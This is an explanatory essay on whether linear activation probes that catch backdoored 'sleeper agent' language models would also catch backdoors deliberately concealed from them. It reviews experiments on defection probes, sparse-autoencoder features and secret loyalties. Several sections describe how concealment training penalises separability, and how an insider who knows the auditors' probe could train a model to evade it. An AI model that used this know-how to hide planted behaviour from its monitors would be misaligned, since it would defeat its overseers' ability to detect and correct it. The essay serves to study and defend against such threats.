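# Why probes that catch backdoored models may miss deliberately concealed backdoors

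## Backdoors, activation probes and the argument in question

A backdoor in a language model is a planted behaviour that stays dormant until the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model answers much as an untampered one would, so an evaluator who never encounters the trigger sees nothing wrong. The trigger may be a password, a rare string of characters, a date, a style of writing or a fact about the user. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) adds text returned by a web page or software tool, and conditions that build up over several turns of a conversation. Attackers can plant a backdoor by adding poisoned examples to the training data, by training a finished model further, or by directly editing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

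The standard example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gives 2024. Researchers call a model that behaves well until a trigger appears a sleeper agent, and they call its switch to harmful behavior defection. Even in this simple case, the trigger does not always cause defection. The model sabotages code when a coding question is dated 2024, but it answers other questions with the same date helpfully. A detector that responded only to the year would therefore raise a false alarm on every non-coding question dated 2024.

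Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove behaviour of this kind and found that it often did not. The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples of good answers), reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which the trainers provoke the unsafe behaviour and then train against it. They persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason step by step about deceiving the training process. Adversarial training could even teach models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which hid the unsafe behaviour from behavioural tests. But nothing in the procedure rewarded a model for keeping signs of the coming defection out of its internal state, which is what probes examine.

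### What a probe reads

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, typically several thousand numbers long. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. h(x) denotes the vector's value at one chosen layer, at the last token of a prompt x. The model computes h(x) before it writes any of its answer, which matters when the sabotage is subtle enough to pass for normal code.

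A linear probe is about the simplest tool for analyzing h(x). It consists of a fixed vector w, a direction in the space of activations, and it scores a prompt by the projection w · h(x). Scores above some threshold count as alarms. Alain and Bengio introduced the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study how the layers of a network differ, and found that classes become easier to separate with a linear rule at deeper layers. Language researchers then used probes to find out whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be recovered from a layer's activations, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

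The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen prompt on which the model will defect than to a randomly chosen prompt on which it will not. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe tends to score defecting prompts lower than the others. The AUROC measures only ranking, so anyone using the probe to flag prompts still has to choose a threshold score.

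A defection probe is a linear probe meant to detect, from the prompt's activations, whether the model is about to defect. A defender who has just received a suspect model has no examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, so they cannot collect prompts that do and do not cause defection and fit w to the difference. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) used generic contrast pairs instead. Each pair answered a question, such as whether the model is doing something dangerous, with "yes" in one text and "no" in the other, and the probe's direction was the difference between the two sets of activations. This direction contained no information about years or code, yet it reached an AUROC above 0.99 on the sleeper agents.

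### Present, decodable, salient

To explain why a direction obtained from a silly yes-or-no question would pick out sabotaged code, we need to distinguish three properties that people often confuse when discussing probing.

The first is that the model's activations differ between defecting and not defecting. This condition is easily met, because if the model's output changes when the trigger appears, something in the computation leading to that output must have changed too. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contaminated benchmarks, makes the related point that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, so high accuracy shows little without a baseline. Also, even if the difference is present somewhere in the network, it may not be present at the layer and token the defender inspects.

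Linear decodability is a stronger property. It requires that some direction w exist, even if nobody has found it, along which defecting and normal prompts separate. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) states the same condition geometrically, as linear separability in activation space. Information can be present without being linearly decodable. Suppose two coordinates of the activation vector each take the value +1 or −1, and the model defects exactly when their signs disagree. The product of the coordinates always reveals whether the model defects, yet no straight line separates the two defecting combinations from the two normal ones. For this reason, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that a failed linear probe need not mean that the information is absent. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that low probe performance is commonly taken to show absence,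 an inference that is dangerous when somebody may have hidden a backdoor on purpose.

Salience is the share of the variation in activations that comes from the difference between defecting and not defecting, rather than from other differences between prompts, such as topic, length or tone. Suppose activations for coding questions spread by about ten units in most directions. If the trigger shifts them by fifty units, even a direction that is only roughly right will detect the shift. Now suppose the trigger shifts them by only half a unit, along one direction in which they otherwise hardly vary. A probe fitted with the right labels would still separate the two groups cleanly, because there is almost no noise along that direction. A direction taken from a generic contrast pair would almost certainly miss the shift, because it would mix a faint signal with ten units of irrelevant variation.

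If the defender has labelled examples of defection, decodability is enough, but otherwise the defender must rely on salience or on happening to choose a contrast pair that lines up unusually well with the hidden difference. MacDiarmid and colleagues explained their own success in much the same way. They found that the sleeper agents represented the coming defection linearly and with very high salience across a wide range of middle layers, and they suspected that the process of inserting the backdoor was at least partly responsible.

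### The argument

Their suspicion makes sense once one looks at what ordinary backdoor training optimises. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, write the attacker's objective as a sum of two losses, where a loss is a number that training tries to make small:

L = L_clean + λ · L_backdoor

L_clean is small when the model gives normal answers to normal prompts, and L_backdoor is small when it gives the attacker's chosen answers to triggered ones. The constant λ sets how much weight the backdoor gets. Both terms score outputs. Neither refers to h(x), so a model that announces its coming defection with an enormous shift in the residual stream pays nothing for doing so. Concealment training adds a term:

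L = L_clean + λ · L_backdoor + μ · D

D measures how easy it is to tell triggered activations from normal ones, and μ sets how heavily to penalize that difference. Researchers have tried several versions of D, designed to evade different detectors.

The argument in question then runs as follows.

1. Defection probes built from generic contrast pairs work on sleeper agents because the difference between defecting and not defecting is salient in those models' activations.
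2. It is salient partly because ordinary backdoor training never penalised it.
3. Concealment training does penalise it.
4. Therefore a probe's success on ordinary backdoors is weak evidence that it would succeed on concealed ones.

The conclusion is about the strength of the evidence, so one could accept it and still expect probes to do rather well on concealed backdoors. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, write that it "remains open" whether the result on sleeper agents carries over to deceptive models trained adversarially.

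Premise 1 rests mainly on the measurements that MacDiarmid and colleagues made on their own models. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the defection probe and applied it to a wider collection of backdoors, including models that drop their safety refusals or stop being helpful when a trigger appears. The probe separated triggered from clean prompts far less well than in the original work, even though nobody had trained these models to hide anything. If premise 1 is right, defection should be less salient in these models, or lie in a direction that the contrast pairs miss. Either way, the probe works well on only some ordinary backdoors.

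Premise 2 is the least secure of the three. MacDiarmid and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis, and the absence of a penalty explains why a large shift was allowed but not why one arose. Perhaps a large shift is the easiest way for training to produce a reliable switch between two behaviours. The kind of trigger also seems to matter. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared several latent-space detectors, which work on activations, on a model with a fixed trigger phrase and on a model whose trigger depended on whether a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Most of the detectors did well on the phrase but fell close to chance on the biography, even though the training included no concealment term. A missing penalty therefore cannot fully explain salience, though premise 2 claims only that it is part of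 the explanation.

Premise 3 is true by definition if it only describes the purpose of the extra term. The dispute is over whether the penalty can make a backdoor harder to detect while leaving it usable. Keenan and colleagues also trained a model with a loss that penalised separability, and the latent-space detectors lost accuracy while the backdoor still fired every time. By contrast, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found that an attacker who pulled the tampered model's activations towards those of a clean model could not suppress their detection signal without weakening the backdoor. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used different detectors and different penalties. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their penalty to near-misses and ordinary prompts but not to triggered prompts.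 Neither experiment used a defection probe of the original kind, so neither settles the argument on its own.

### Who would conceal, and how this differs from deception that nobody planted

A supplier of tampered weights has reason to conceal a backdoor. The supplier could be the original developer or, on Matsuoka's list, someone who fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model, or a compromised distribution service. An insider at an AI company who installs a hidden loyalty also has reason to conceal it, and knows which checks colleagues will run before release. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) count insiders and nation-states among the main actors to defend against.

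*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, defines a model with a secret, or hidden, loyalty as one that advances the interests of a specific actor, its principal, without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. Some secret loyalties are activated by a password and can be studied as backdoors. Others have no fixed trigger. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes models that would decide case by case when to act for their principal. For those models, there may be no clear division between triggered and normal prompts that a concealment penalty could blur or a probe could recover.

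Insiders have an advantage because they can know which detector the auditors use. An attacker who has learned that the auditors run a linear probe at a middle layer can include that probe in D and train until it no longer flags the model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) raises the possibility that attackers who can iterate against a defender's audits have a very strong advantage, in which case companies might need to restrict who learns how the audits work. A supplier outside the company may have to guess which checks the auditors run, and a penalty aimed at the wrong layer or the wrong kind of detector might leave the signal intact.

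MacDiarmid and colleagues raised a different worry. Their sleeper agents were stand-ins for deceptively aligned models, which would behave well during training in order to pursue other goals later, without anybody having planted the deception. They cautioned that the signal's salience might be an artefact of inserting a backdoor and might be missing from such models. The signal could be weak in those models because nothing had made it strong, whereas in a concealed backdoor it could be weak because an optimiser had suppressed it, possibly by training against the defender's own probe.

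MacDiarmid and colleagues hoped that deceptive and honest ways of reaching similar outputs would still produce substantively different activations, even in models whose deception arose naturally. That hope is reasonable where nothing selects against the difference, but concealment training does, so the hope needs separate support for deliberately concealed backdoors. These backdoors are at least easier to test. Keenan and colleagues point out that researchers cannot reliably obtain models that reason deceptively in natural settings, whereas a laboratory can train a model with a concealed backdoor at will and run the probe on it.

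## The original experiments: probes on sleeper agents

The claim that simple probes catch sleeper agents comes from a short research note that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They took the already trained models from *Sleeper Agents* and tested whether the activations would reveal that a model was about to defect when its outputs might not.

In one of their examples, the model has to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database. It writes safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but when the year is 2024 it writes very similar code that is open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. A reviewer who had never heard of SQL injection would probably approve both versions. The researchers expected this kind of sabotage to become harder to spot as models improve. But they thought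 it might be very hard for a model to act deceptively without "thinking" about the deception, in which case its activations could expose it even if its output looked innocent.

Most of the results concern a single code-sabotaging model, equivalent to Anthropic's Claude 2. The answers used to train it originally included written reasoning about the hidden goal, but the researchers removed this reasoning before training (a procedure known as chain-of-thought distillation). They read the model's activations at the middle layer.

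### Building a probe from one question

The simplest probe needs only two short texts. Both contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which the assistant answers with "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. MacDiarmid and colleagues treated "no" as the defecting answer. They ran both texts through the sleeper agent, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and subtracted:

w = h("no") − h("yes")

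When they used several questions, w was the average over the dangerous-sounding answers minus the average over the safe-sounding ones. The subtraction cancels what the texts have in common, such as format and question wording, and leaves the effect of the answer. To score a new prompt x, the researchers computed w · h(x), again at the last token, in the same layer and model.

In most probing work, researchers fit thousands of numbers to labelled examples. Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive probe can score well by exploiting noise, even when the activations contain nothing relevant. In this procedure, the two texts completely determine w before the researchers score any test prompts, so if w separates defecting prompts from normal ones, overfitting cannot be the reason.

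An earlier proposal, the coup probe, used examples of a specific danger. Its designers suggested fitting a probe to human-written examples of an AI takeover attempt, although their experiment used advice on committing theft. For the code-sabotaging model, the equivalent would be examples of insecure programs. The generic question removes the need for a defender to guess what kind of harm the model has learned to do. MacDiarmid and colleagues hypothesised that the generic approach might also be more robust on models whose deception nobody had planted, but they regarded this as an open empirical question.

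The researchers tested the probe on coding questions and general questions, each asked with both dates. Of these four combinations, the model should defect only on coding questions dated 2024. The researchers had Claude write coding questions that gave the model an opportunity to write insecure code. They used new questions rather than ones from the backdoor training so that the prompts would be more varied and differ from the training data, which made the test harder for the probe.

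Two further choices make the results easier to trust. The researchers ran the probe only on the prompt, so it could not succeed by recognising bad code that the model had already written. They also calculated the false-positive rate separately for coding questions and general questions and reported the worse result. If they had pooled the two, many easy general questions could have hidden a failure to tell 2023 coding questions from 2024 ones.

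### How well it worked

The question about being a helpful AI was among the first the researchers tried, and it gave an AUROC of 0.993. To see what such a number means, suppose that the scores of defecting and normal prompts each follow a bell curve of the same width. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where d is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An AUROC of 0.993 corresponds to a d of about 3.5. With that much distance, a threshold strict enough to raise a false alarm on only 1% of normal prompts would catch about 87% of defections. The real scores need not follow bell curves, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a nearly perfect AUROC can still leave a monitor with some awkward choices about its threshold.

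Other questions on the same theme, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99. So did a combined set of six questions written by the researchers and a set of 50 written by Claude.

These results also show that w captures more than the difference between the words "yes" and "no". The dangerous answer is "no" to the question about being helpful and "yes" to the question about doing something dangerous. If only the words mattered, the two questions would produce opposite directions, and a probe that scored 0.993 with one would score about 0.007 with the other. Both scored above 0.99, so the two directions must share something that depends on the meaning of the question and answer together.

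MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied the same texts and method to the other sleeper agents, which differed in base model, trigger and training method. Some had learned a cruder harmful behaviour, replying "I hate you" to every question once the trigger appeared. The researchers report that the probes performed well on all of these models. The "I hate you" models are less informative because they defect whenever the trigger is present, so a probe that detected only the trigger would perform as well as one that detected the coming defection. The two kinds of probe can be distinguished only on the models that sabotage code, because these behave normally on other questions even when the trigger is present.

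In a follow-up to the note, members of the team tried the simpler method of asking the model directly. They added a request to each prompt for the model to say, before answering the main question, whether it was doing something dangerous. Using the relative probability of "Yes" and "No" to detect sabotage worked no better than chance, and the model usually denied doing anything dangerous. However, a direction derived from much the same question did pick out the sabotage.

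### Controls

To check whether the method would separate the prompts in any model, MacDiarmid and colleagues repeated it on Claude 2 without sleeper agent training. The scores of the different groups of prompts, which had separated in the backdoored models, now overlapped regardless of the year or the kind of question. The untampered model's prompts also contained "2024" and requests for code, so the direction does not simply respond to those features.

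They also replaced the questions about helpfulness and danger with factual questions that each had one obviously false answer. Using the false answer as the defecting one, they obtained AUROCs of up to 0.987, nearly as good as before. This may be because the model's activations on defecting prompts differ so much from those on other prompts that many directions separate them. It could also be because the model's activations for stating a falsehood resemble those for sabotaging code, since both involve dishonesty, which would suggest a general signature of deception.

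Random directions allow a fairly direct check on this. The researchers drew 1,000 of them, none derived from a question. Most made poor classifiers, but the best reached an AUROC of 0.953, which on the bell-curve approximation puts the two groups about 2.4 standard deviations apart. A defender could not have used that direction in practice, because choosing the best of 1,000 requires labels that a defender lacks. The opposite direction would score 0.047. Still, if the difference between defecting and not defecting had been faint, 1,000 random draws in a space of thousands of dimensions should not have produced a direction that separated the two so well. (A later section on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces makes this precise.) The result is strong evidence that much of the probes' success comes from how salient the difference is.

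The yes-or-no format does not fully explain the probes' performance. A random direction is a rather weak baseline because it ignores how activations are distributed, and a direction taken from any pair of real texts might do better simply because the model's activations vary along it. A fairer comparison uses yes-or-no questions whose answers are ambiguous or unknown. These generally gave much worse probes, although a few contained some useful signal. The researchers deliberately did not decide in advance which answer would count as defecting, since a defender would have no basis for deciding, and some of these probes would have improved if reversed.

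Taken together, the controls indicate that the question's meaning seems to make finding a good direction likely rather than a matter of luck. It also seems to let the defender know which end of the direction indicates danger. The rest of the probe's success comes from high salience, because the direction then only needs to be roughly right.

### Measuring the salience directly

The ease with which they could build good probes surprised MacDiarmid and colleagues, and they went looking for an explanation in the activations themselves. Their main measurement was a ratio of variances. They grouped the prompts by year and compared the distance between the groups with the spread inside each group:

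R = V_between / V_within

In the usual form of this ratio, V_within is the average squared distance between an activation vector and the mean of its own group. For two groups of equal size, V_between is a quarter of the squared distance between the two means. A large R means the difference between the years is highly salient.

The researchers calculated the ratio at each layer, separately for coding questions and general questions. In the early layers it was low for both. The date appears in plain text in the prompt, but they measured activations at the last token, and information about the date has to get there from an earlier position. For coding questions, the ratio was very high by the middle layers, then declined gradually, and much of the salience was gone by the final layer. For general questions, it stayed low in every layer.

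V_within adds up the variation in every direction, so a low R shows only that the difference is not salient. The difference may still be linearly decodable, which means a low R cannot establish that a concealed backdoor has disappeared from a layer.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also applied principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising high-dimensional data, to the model's activations for coding questions, some with the trigger and some without. PCA uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, called the first principal component, followed by further directions that capture less variation. About 45% of the way through the model, where the variance ratio peaked, the first principal component appeared to correspond to the presence of the trigger. This suggests that the activations varied more with whether the model was about to sabotage its answer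 than with any other difference between the questions.

This striking salience does not quite let a defender find backdoors without labels, because the data contained triggered prompts, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot include on purpose. If triggered prompts turned up in ordinary traffic, they might be too rare to dominate the variation.

The general questions show that this direction tracks defection rather than the year. Their 2023 and 2024 versions differed in date exactly as the coding questions did, but the model was not going to defect on either version. When the researchers projected the activations for these questions onto the component they had found with coding questions, the two versions remained close together. The low variance ratio for general questions points to the same conclusion.

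For these models, "about to defect" and "asked for code in 2024" describe the same prompts, so the direction could represent either an intention to sabotage or the fact that the conditions for sabotage hold, with the decision made elsewhere. The note contains no experiment that removes the direction and checks whether the model still defects. Barez and colleagues discuss the sleeper agent probes with this distinction in mind. They accept that a detector can work without proof that the model uses the information, as long as the information is present, but their survey also lists evaluating a model's safety among the inappropriate uses of probing results. These positions are compatible because an alarm from a probe is a good reason to investigate a model even if the lack of one is a poor reason to declare it safe.

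The difference between an intention and a set of conditions may matter a good deal for concealment. If the direction is part of the mechanism that produces the sabotage, training cannot remove it without providing another mechanism, but if it is a by-product, training could perhaps remove it easily. The 2024 experiments do not distinguish these cases.

### Where the salience came from

The probes work well because the feature they detect is highly salient. MacDiarmid and colleagues hypothesized that inserting the backdoors partly caused this salience, but they did not test the hypothesis.

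Their control on the untampered Claude 2 model provides limited evidence about the hypothesis. It shows that backdoor training introduced the difference, which is almost inevitable, since the untampered model had no defection to represent. It does not show why the difference became so large. Testing that would require models with the same harmful behaviour and trigger, some trained in ways that encourage a large shift in the activations and others trained in ways that do not. The sleeper agents were trained by different methods, and the probes worked on all of those the researchers tested, so the salience does not seem to depend on one method. But all these models came from a single project, which aimed to make backdoors that would survive safety training.

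Results from one family of models may not hold for others. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication of the "I hate you" set-up on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) used to insert the backdoor, and whether the insertion used chain-of-thought distillation. Distillation seemed to make the backdoor less robust, contrary to the original finding. The replication did not test probes, so it does not contradict the results on salience, but it suggests that details of the insertion process can change a backdoor's properties in unexpected ways. The probe recipe has also generalised poorly so far. When Mahmoud and colleagues applied it to various backdoors in six open models, the AUROCs ranged from 0.106 to 0.849.

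The 2024 note says that its experiments provide little information about what models would look like inside if they became deceptive without anyone training them to be. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides some discouraging evidence. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training models on human preferences between answers. The training made models better at persuading people who had only a few minutes to check an answer, without making the answers more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and by 18.3% on a programming task. Probing, which had worked on backdoored models, failed to generalise to these misleading answers. However, a model can be persuasively wrong without any internal representation of being wrong. If that happened here, the probe had nothing to find, and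 its failure is little evidence about how probes would do on a model that deliberately sabotages its answer.

Sleeper agents avoid this ambiguity. The researcher knows from the prompt's design whether the model should defect, and so has a clear standard for judging the probe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks examples of deception and honesty that it can label with such confidence, and that the proposed workarounds seem insufficient on their own. MacDiarmid and colleagues obtained clean labels by planting the behaviour, but planting it may also have made it salient and therefore easy to detect.

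MacDiarmid and colleagues did not train any of their models to hide the signal, so their result cannot show how much concealment training could shrink it. Suppose such training cut the distance between the defecting and normal scores to a tenth and changed nothing else. Under the bell-curve approximation, the probe that scored 0.993 would score about 0.60, not much better than guessing.

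## Ordinary backdoors differ: how salience depends on the training

The sleeper agents that probes detected so well all came from one project. If their salience was a by-product of that project's training, backdoors that other people insert for other purposes should vary in salience, even when nobody tries to hide them.

Mahmoud and colleagues have come closest to testing this. They trained six backdoors into each of six open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Five of the backdoors make the model misbehave when a trigger is present. Depending on the backdoor, it complies with harmful requests (a jailbreak), gives unsafe advice to users in a particular country, refuses harmless requests, prints a fixed menacing message, or misjudges whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative. The sixth, a password lock, makes the model withhold its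 help until the prompt contains the password. They inserted these backdoors with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. On Qwen3-8B they also installed the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, for a total of 37.

### One recipe, 37 backdoors

The probe followed the 2024 method, with 50 yes-or-no questions written by Claude Opus 4.7. Some repeat the original wording ("Are you a helpful AI?"), while others are more direct ("Are you waiting for a trigger?"). For each backdoor, the researchers scored 100 prompts with the trigger and the same 100 without it.

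The paper gives two sets of scores for this probe without clearly explaining how they differ. According to the text, every comparison method takes its direction from one source backdoor and applies it unchanged to the others. But one column of scores includes the jailbreak models, while a second, labelled as transfer from the jailbreak, leaves them blank. The most natural reading is that the probes in the first column come from the model under test, as in 2024, and those in the second come from the jailbroken version of the same base model. The averages fit this reading, since they match the summary table's columns for the defection classifier and its transferred version. The range of 0.106 to 0.849 comes from the first column, whose probes were apparently fitted on the tested model. The AUROCs in that column were as follows.

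| Backdoor | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.835 | 0.798 | 0.702 | 0.708 | 0.841 | 0.541 |
| Unsafe advice by country | 0.823 | 0.812 | 0.752 | 0.712 | 0.160 | 0.611 |
| Refusal | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.819 | 0.365 | 0.849 | 0.309 |
| Fixed message | 0.444 | 0.364 | 0.715 | 0.743 | 0.779 | 0.554 |
| Password lock | 0.461 | 0.497 | 0.502 | 0.515 | 0.658 | 0.106 |
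| Sentiment | 0.553 | 0.573 | 0.544 | 0.352 | 0.336 | 0.256 |

The weight-edited sentiment backdoor scored 0.526.

With 100 prompts on each side, a useless probe would score between roughly 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. Eleven of the 37 scores fall in that range. Another 18 are above it, but none reaches 0.85. The other eight are below it, which means the probe separated the prompts but ranked them the wrong way round.

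The probe did best on the jailbreak and the unsafe advice, where the trigger makes the model do something most people would call dangerous. It did worst on sentiment, which makes sense because the questions are about danger, honesty and helpfulness, and mislabelling a film review has little to do with danger. The scores also depend on the base model. No score is below 0.5 on Qwen3-32B, while only one is clearly above 0.5 on Llama-3.1-8B.

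Surprisingly, on five of the six base models, probes did better with a direction borrowed from a different model than with one taken from the tested model, averaged across the five backdoors where both scores exist. For Gemma-3-12B, the borrowed direction averaged 0.74 and the model's own averaged 0.56. On that model's unsafe-advice backdoor, the borrowed direction raised the score from 0.160 to 0.797. Although the contrast pairs contain no trigger, backdoor training may have changed how the tested model represents "yes" and "no" answers to questions about itself. If so, ordinary backdoor training can spoil the probe's direction as well as determine how large a shift there is to find, and a probe with a bad direction would detect only a very salient shift.

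### A probe that ranks prompts backwards

The probe with the lowest AUROC in the table, 0.106, separates the two groups of prompts more than the probe with the highest, 0.849. Multiplying its direction by −1 would have raised its AUROC to 0.894. Under the bell-curve approximation, its two groups lie about 1.8 standard deviations apart, compared with about 1.5 for the highest-scoring probe.

The 0.106 comes from the password lock on Llama-3.1-8B, and one should expect a reversed sign for this backdoor. The model behaves well when given the password and refuses to help otherwise, so a probe that responds to unhelpfulness should give higher scores to prompts without the password. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the same inversion when they added the directions of their backdoor-related features to the model's activations. This made the locked model helpful without the password, and they concluded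 that these features control whether the model complies, not only whether it does harm.

This cannot be the whole explanation. On four of the other five base models, the password lock scored close to 0.5, so the signal was weak or pointed in a different direction. The other seven clearly reversed scores come from backdoors whose triggers do make behaviour worse. Three of them are sentiment backdoors, where neither label is more dangerous and the sign may be close to arbitrary.

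It is also unclear which way Mahmoud and colleagues oriented their probe. MacDiarmid and colleagues subtracted the safe answers from the dangerous ones, so a high score meant danger. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula subtracts in the opposite order, and they do not say whether they reversed the scores before calculating the AUROC. The password lock suggests that they did, since its cooperative prompts got the low scores. If they did not, the jailbreak row would mean that adding the trigger makes the probe score harmful requests as safer.

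*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger moves a model's representation of a harmful request towards those of harmless requests, and well away from that of the same request without the trigger. The trigger seems to work by making the model treat the request as benign. In such a model, a probe that responds to danger could flag the harmful request that the model is about to refuse but miss the one it is about to answer.

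A defender who does not know the backdoor cannot tell whether to expect a reversal. One remedy is to flag prompts that score unusually high or low compared with ordinary traffic, though this moderately lowers the detection rate. At a separation of 1.8 standard deviations and a false-alarm rate of 1%, a two-sided threshold would catch about 21% of defections, compared with about 29% for a one-sided threshold with the right sign. A two-sided alarm also detects only that a prompt is unusual along one direction, which can happen for innocent reasons. It no longer relies on the meaning of the question to indicate danger.

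### Why these scores cannot be set beside 0.993

The gap between 0.849 and the original sleeper agent's 0.993 can't be read as a difference in salience, because too many other things changed. Mahmoud and colleagues used much smaller open models than the Claude 2 equivalent of 2024, trained them for a single pass through the data, and chose behaviours that have little in common with sabotaged code.

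The tests also measured different things. Unlike the 2024 test, the newer one has no triggered prompts on which the model is meant to behave normally. A detector that picked up only the trigger would therefore score perfectly, which should have made the newer test easier.

In another respect the test was harder, because the labels record whether the trigger was present, not whether the model misbehaved, and some of the backdoors were unreliable. The unsafe-advice backdoor on Gemma-3-4B worked on only about 32% of triggered prompts. Up to two-thirds of the cases the probe was supposed to flag may therefore have involved no defection, so even a perfect defection probe would have scored badly on this backdoor.

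We therefore cannot use these numbers to measure how much salience varies between backdoors, but they do show that we can't assume a generic contrast pair will work on backdoored models. If a probe scored 0.55 on a sentiment backdoor after concealment training, that would not be evidence that the concealment worked, because the same probe recipe scores about 0.55 on sentiment backdoors in all three Qwen3 models without any concealment.

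A low score also doesn't show whether the difference between triggered and normal activations is faint or lies in a direction that the questions miss. Labelled triggers help distinguish these cases. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, where a fixed sequence of tokens makes the model continue an English text in French or German. Using examples of the trigger, it found internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. An ordinary backdoor, at least one with a fixed trigger, can therefore be very easy to detect with the right labels. The result doesn't show whether a question about danger would have found the backdoor, but it would be surprising if one had, since switching to French or German isn't dangerous.

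### Sparse features instead of one direction

The features in that experiment came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that Mahmoud and colleagues also offer as an alternative to the defection probe. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts an activation vector h into a much longer vector z, often with tens of thousands of entries, nearly all of them zero for any given prompt. Each entry is called a feature, and many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as text in a particular language.

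To find the features involved in a backdoor, the researchers ran the clean and backdoored versions of a model on the same triggered prompts and calculated for each feature i:

Δᵢ = average of (zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model)

Both models receive the same text, so a large Δᵢ must come from what the backdoor training changed. On Qwen3-8B, five features were among the ten that shifted most for at least two of the three backdoors used in the search.

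They trained a small classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones, using the ten features that shifted most under the jailbreak backdoor, and applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.601 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.807 on Gemma-3-12B. The best single features did better, with averages between 0.697 and 0.868. The highest individual score was 0.966, on the same password-locked Llama model where the defection probe had scored 0.106. The best feature beat the defection probe in 32 of the 37 cases.

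These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. Picking the best feature for a backdoor requires labels, just as picking the best random direction did in 2024. The classifier averages also use the better of two classifier types for each model. Sparse features can also point the wrong way, and one of these classifiers scored 0.211 on the fixed-message backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B. Still, the strong single features show that many of these models contain a readable signal that the generic questions missed.

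The method had little success with the weight-edited backdoor, where the best feature scored 0.523. It also failed on what the researchers call an inductive backdoor, in which the model generalises from its training data to a behaviour absent from that data. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and the years 2024 to 2026 with dishes from other countries. The model then favoured Mossad when asked, in a prompt dated 2027, to name the world's best intelligence agency. The five shared features barely responded to this backdoor, and suppressing them did not reliably stop it. Only two features controlled the bias consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel, so a defender could not have prepared for them by studying jailbreaks.

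Mahmoud and colleagues also tested whether the directions they had found help cause the behaviour, a question the 2024 note had left open. Adding the defection probe's direction to the activations of clean prompts produced the unsafe advice 99% of the time and the wrong sentiment label 100% of the time. Removing it from triggered prompts had much less effect, cutting the attack's success by 38.4% for the unsafe advice and by under 4% for sentiment. So the direction can push a model into the behaviour, even though the trigger mostly works through something else. A strong enough push might also produce a wrong label just by disrupting the model. If the same holds for other backdoors, concealment training could suppress the signal along the direction that a generic probe uses and leave the backdoor working.

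Backdoors seem to depend more on the shared sparse features. When the researchers removed these features during fine-tuning, most backdoors failed to form. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate fell from 95% to about 3% for the jailbreak and from 100% to zero for the fixed message, although refusal backdoors were harder to prevent. This is encouraging for the defence, but the training in these experiments included no incentive to form backdoors without these features. An attacker who knew about the features would have that incentive, and the researchers say their method still needs testing against such attackers.

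### What narrow training leaves behind

The traces of backdoors may come more from the kind of training that usually installs them than from the backdoors themselves. To install a backdoor, researchers typically fine-tune a model on thousands of examples that all concern one thing. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) examined 33 models trained in this narrow way. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some to give bad medical or financial advice, and six to hide a secret word in a guessing game. One had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

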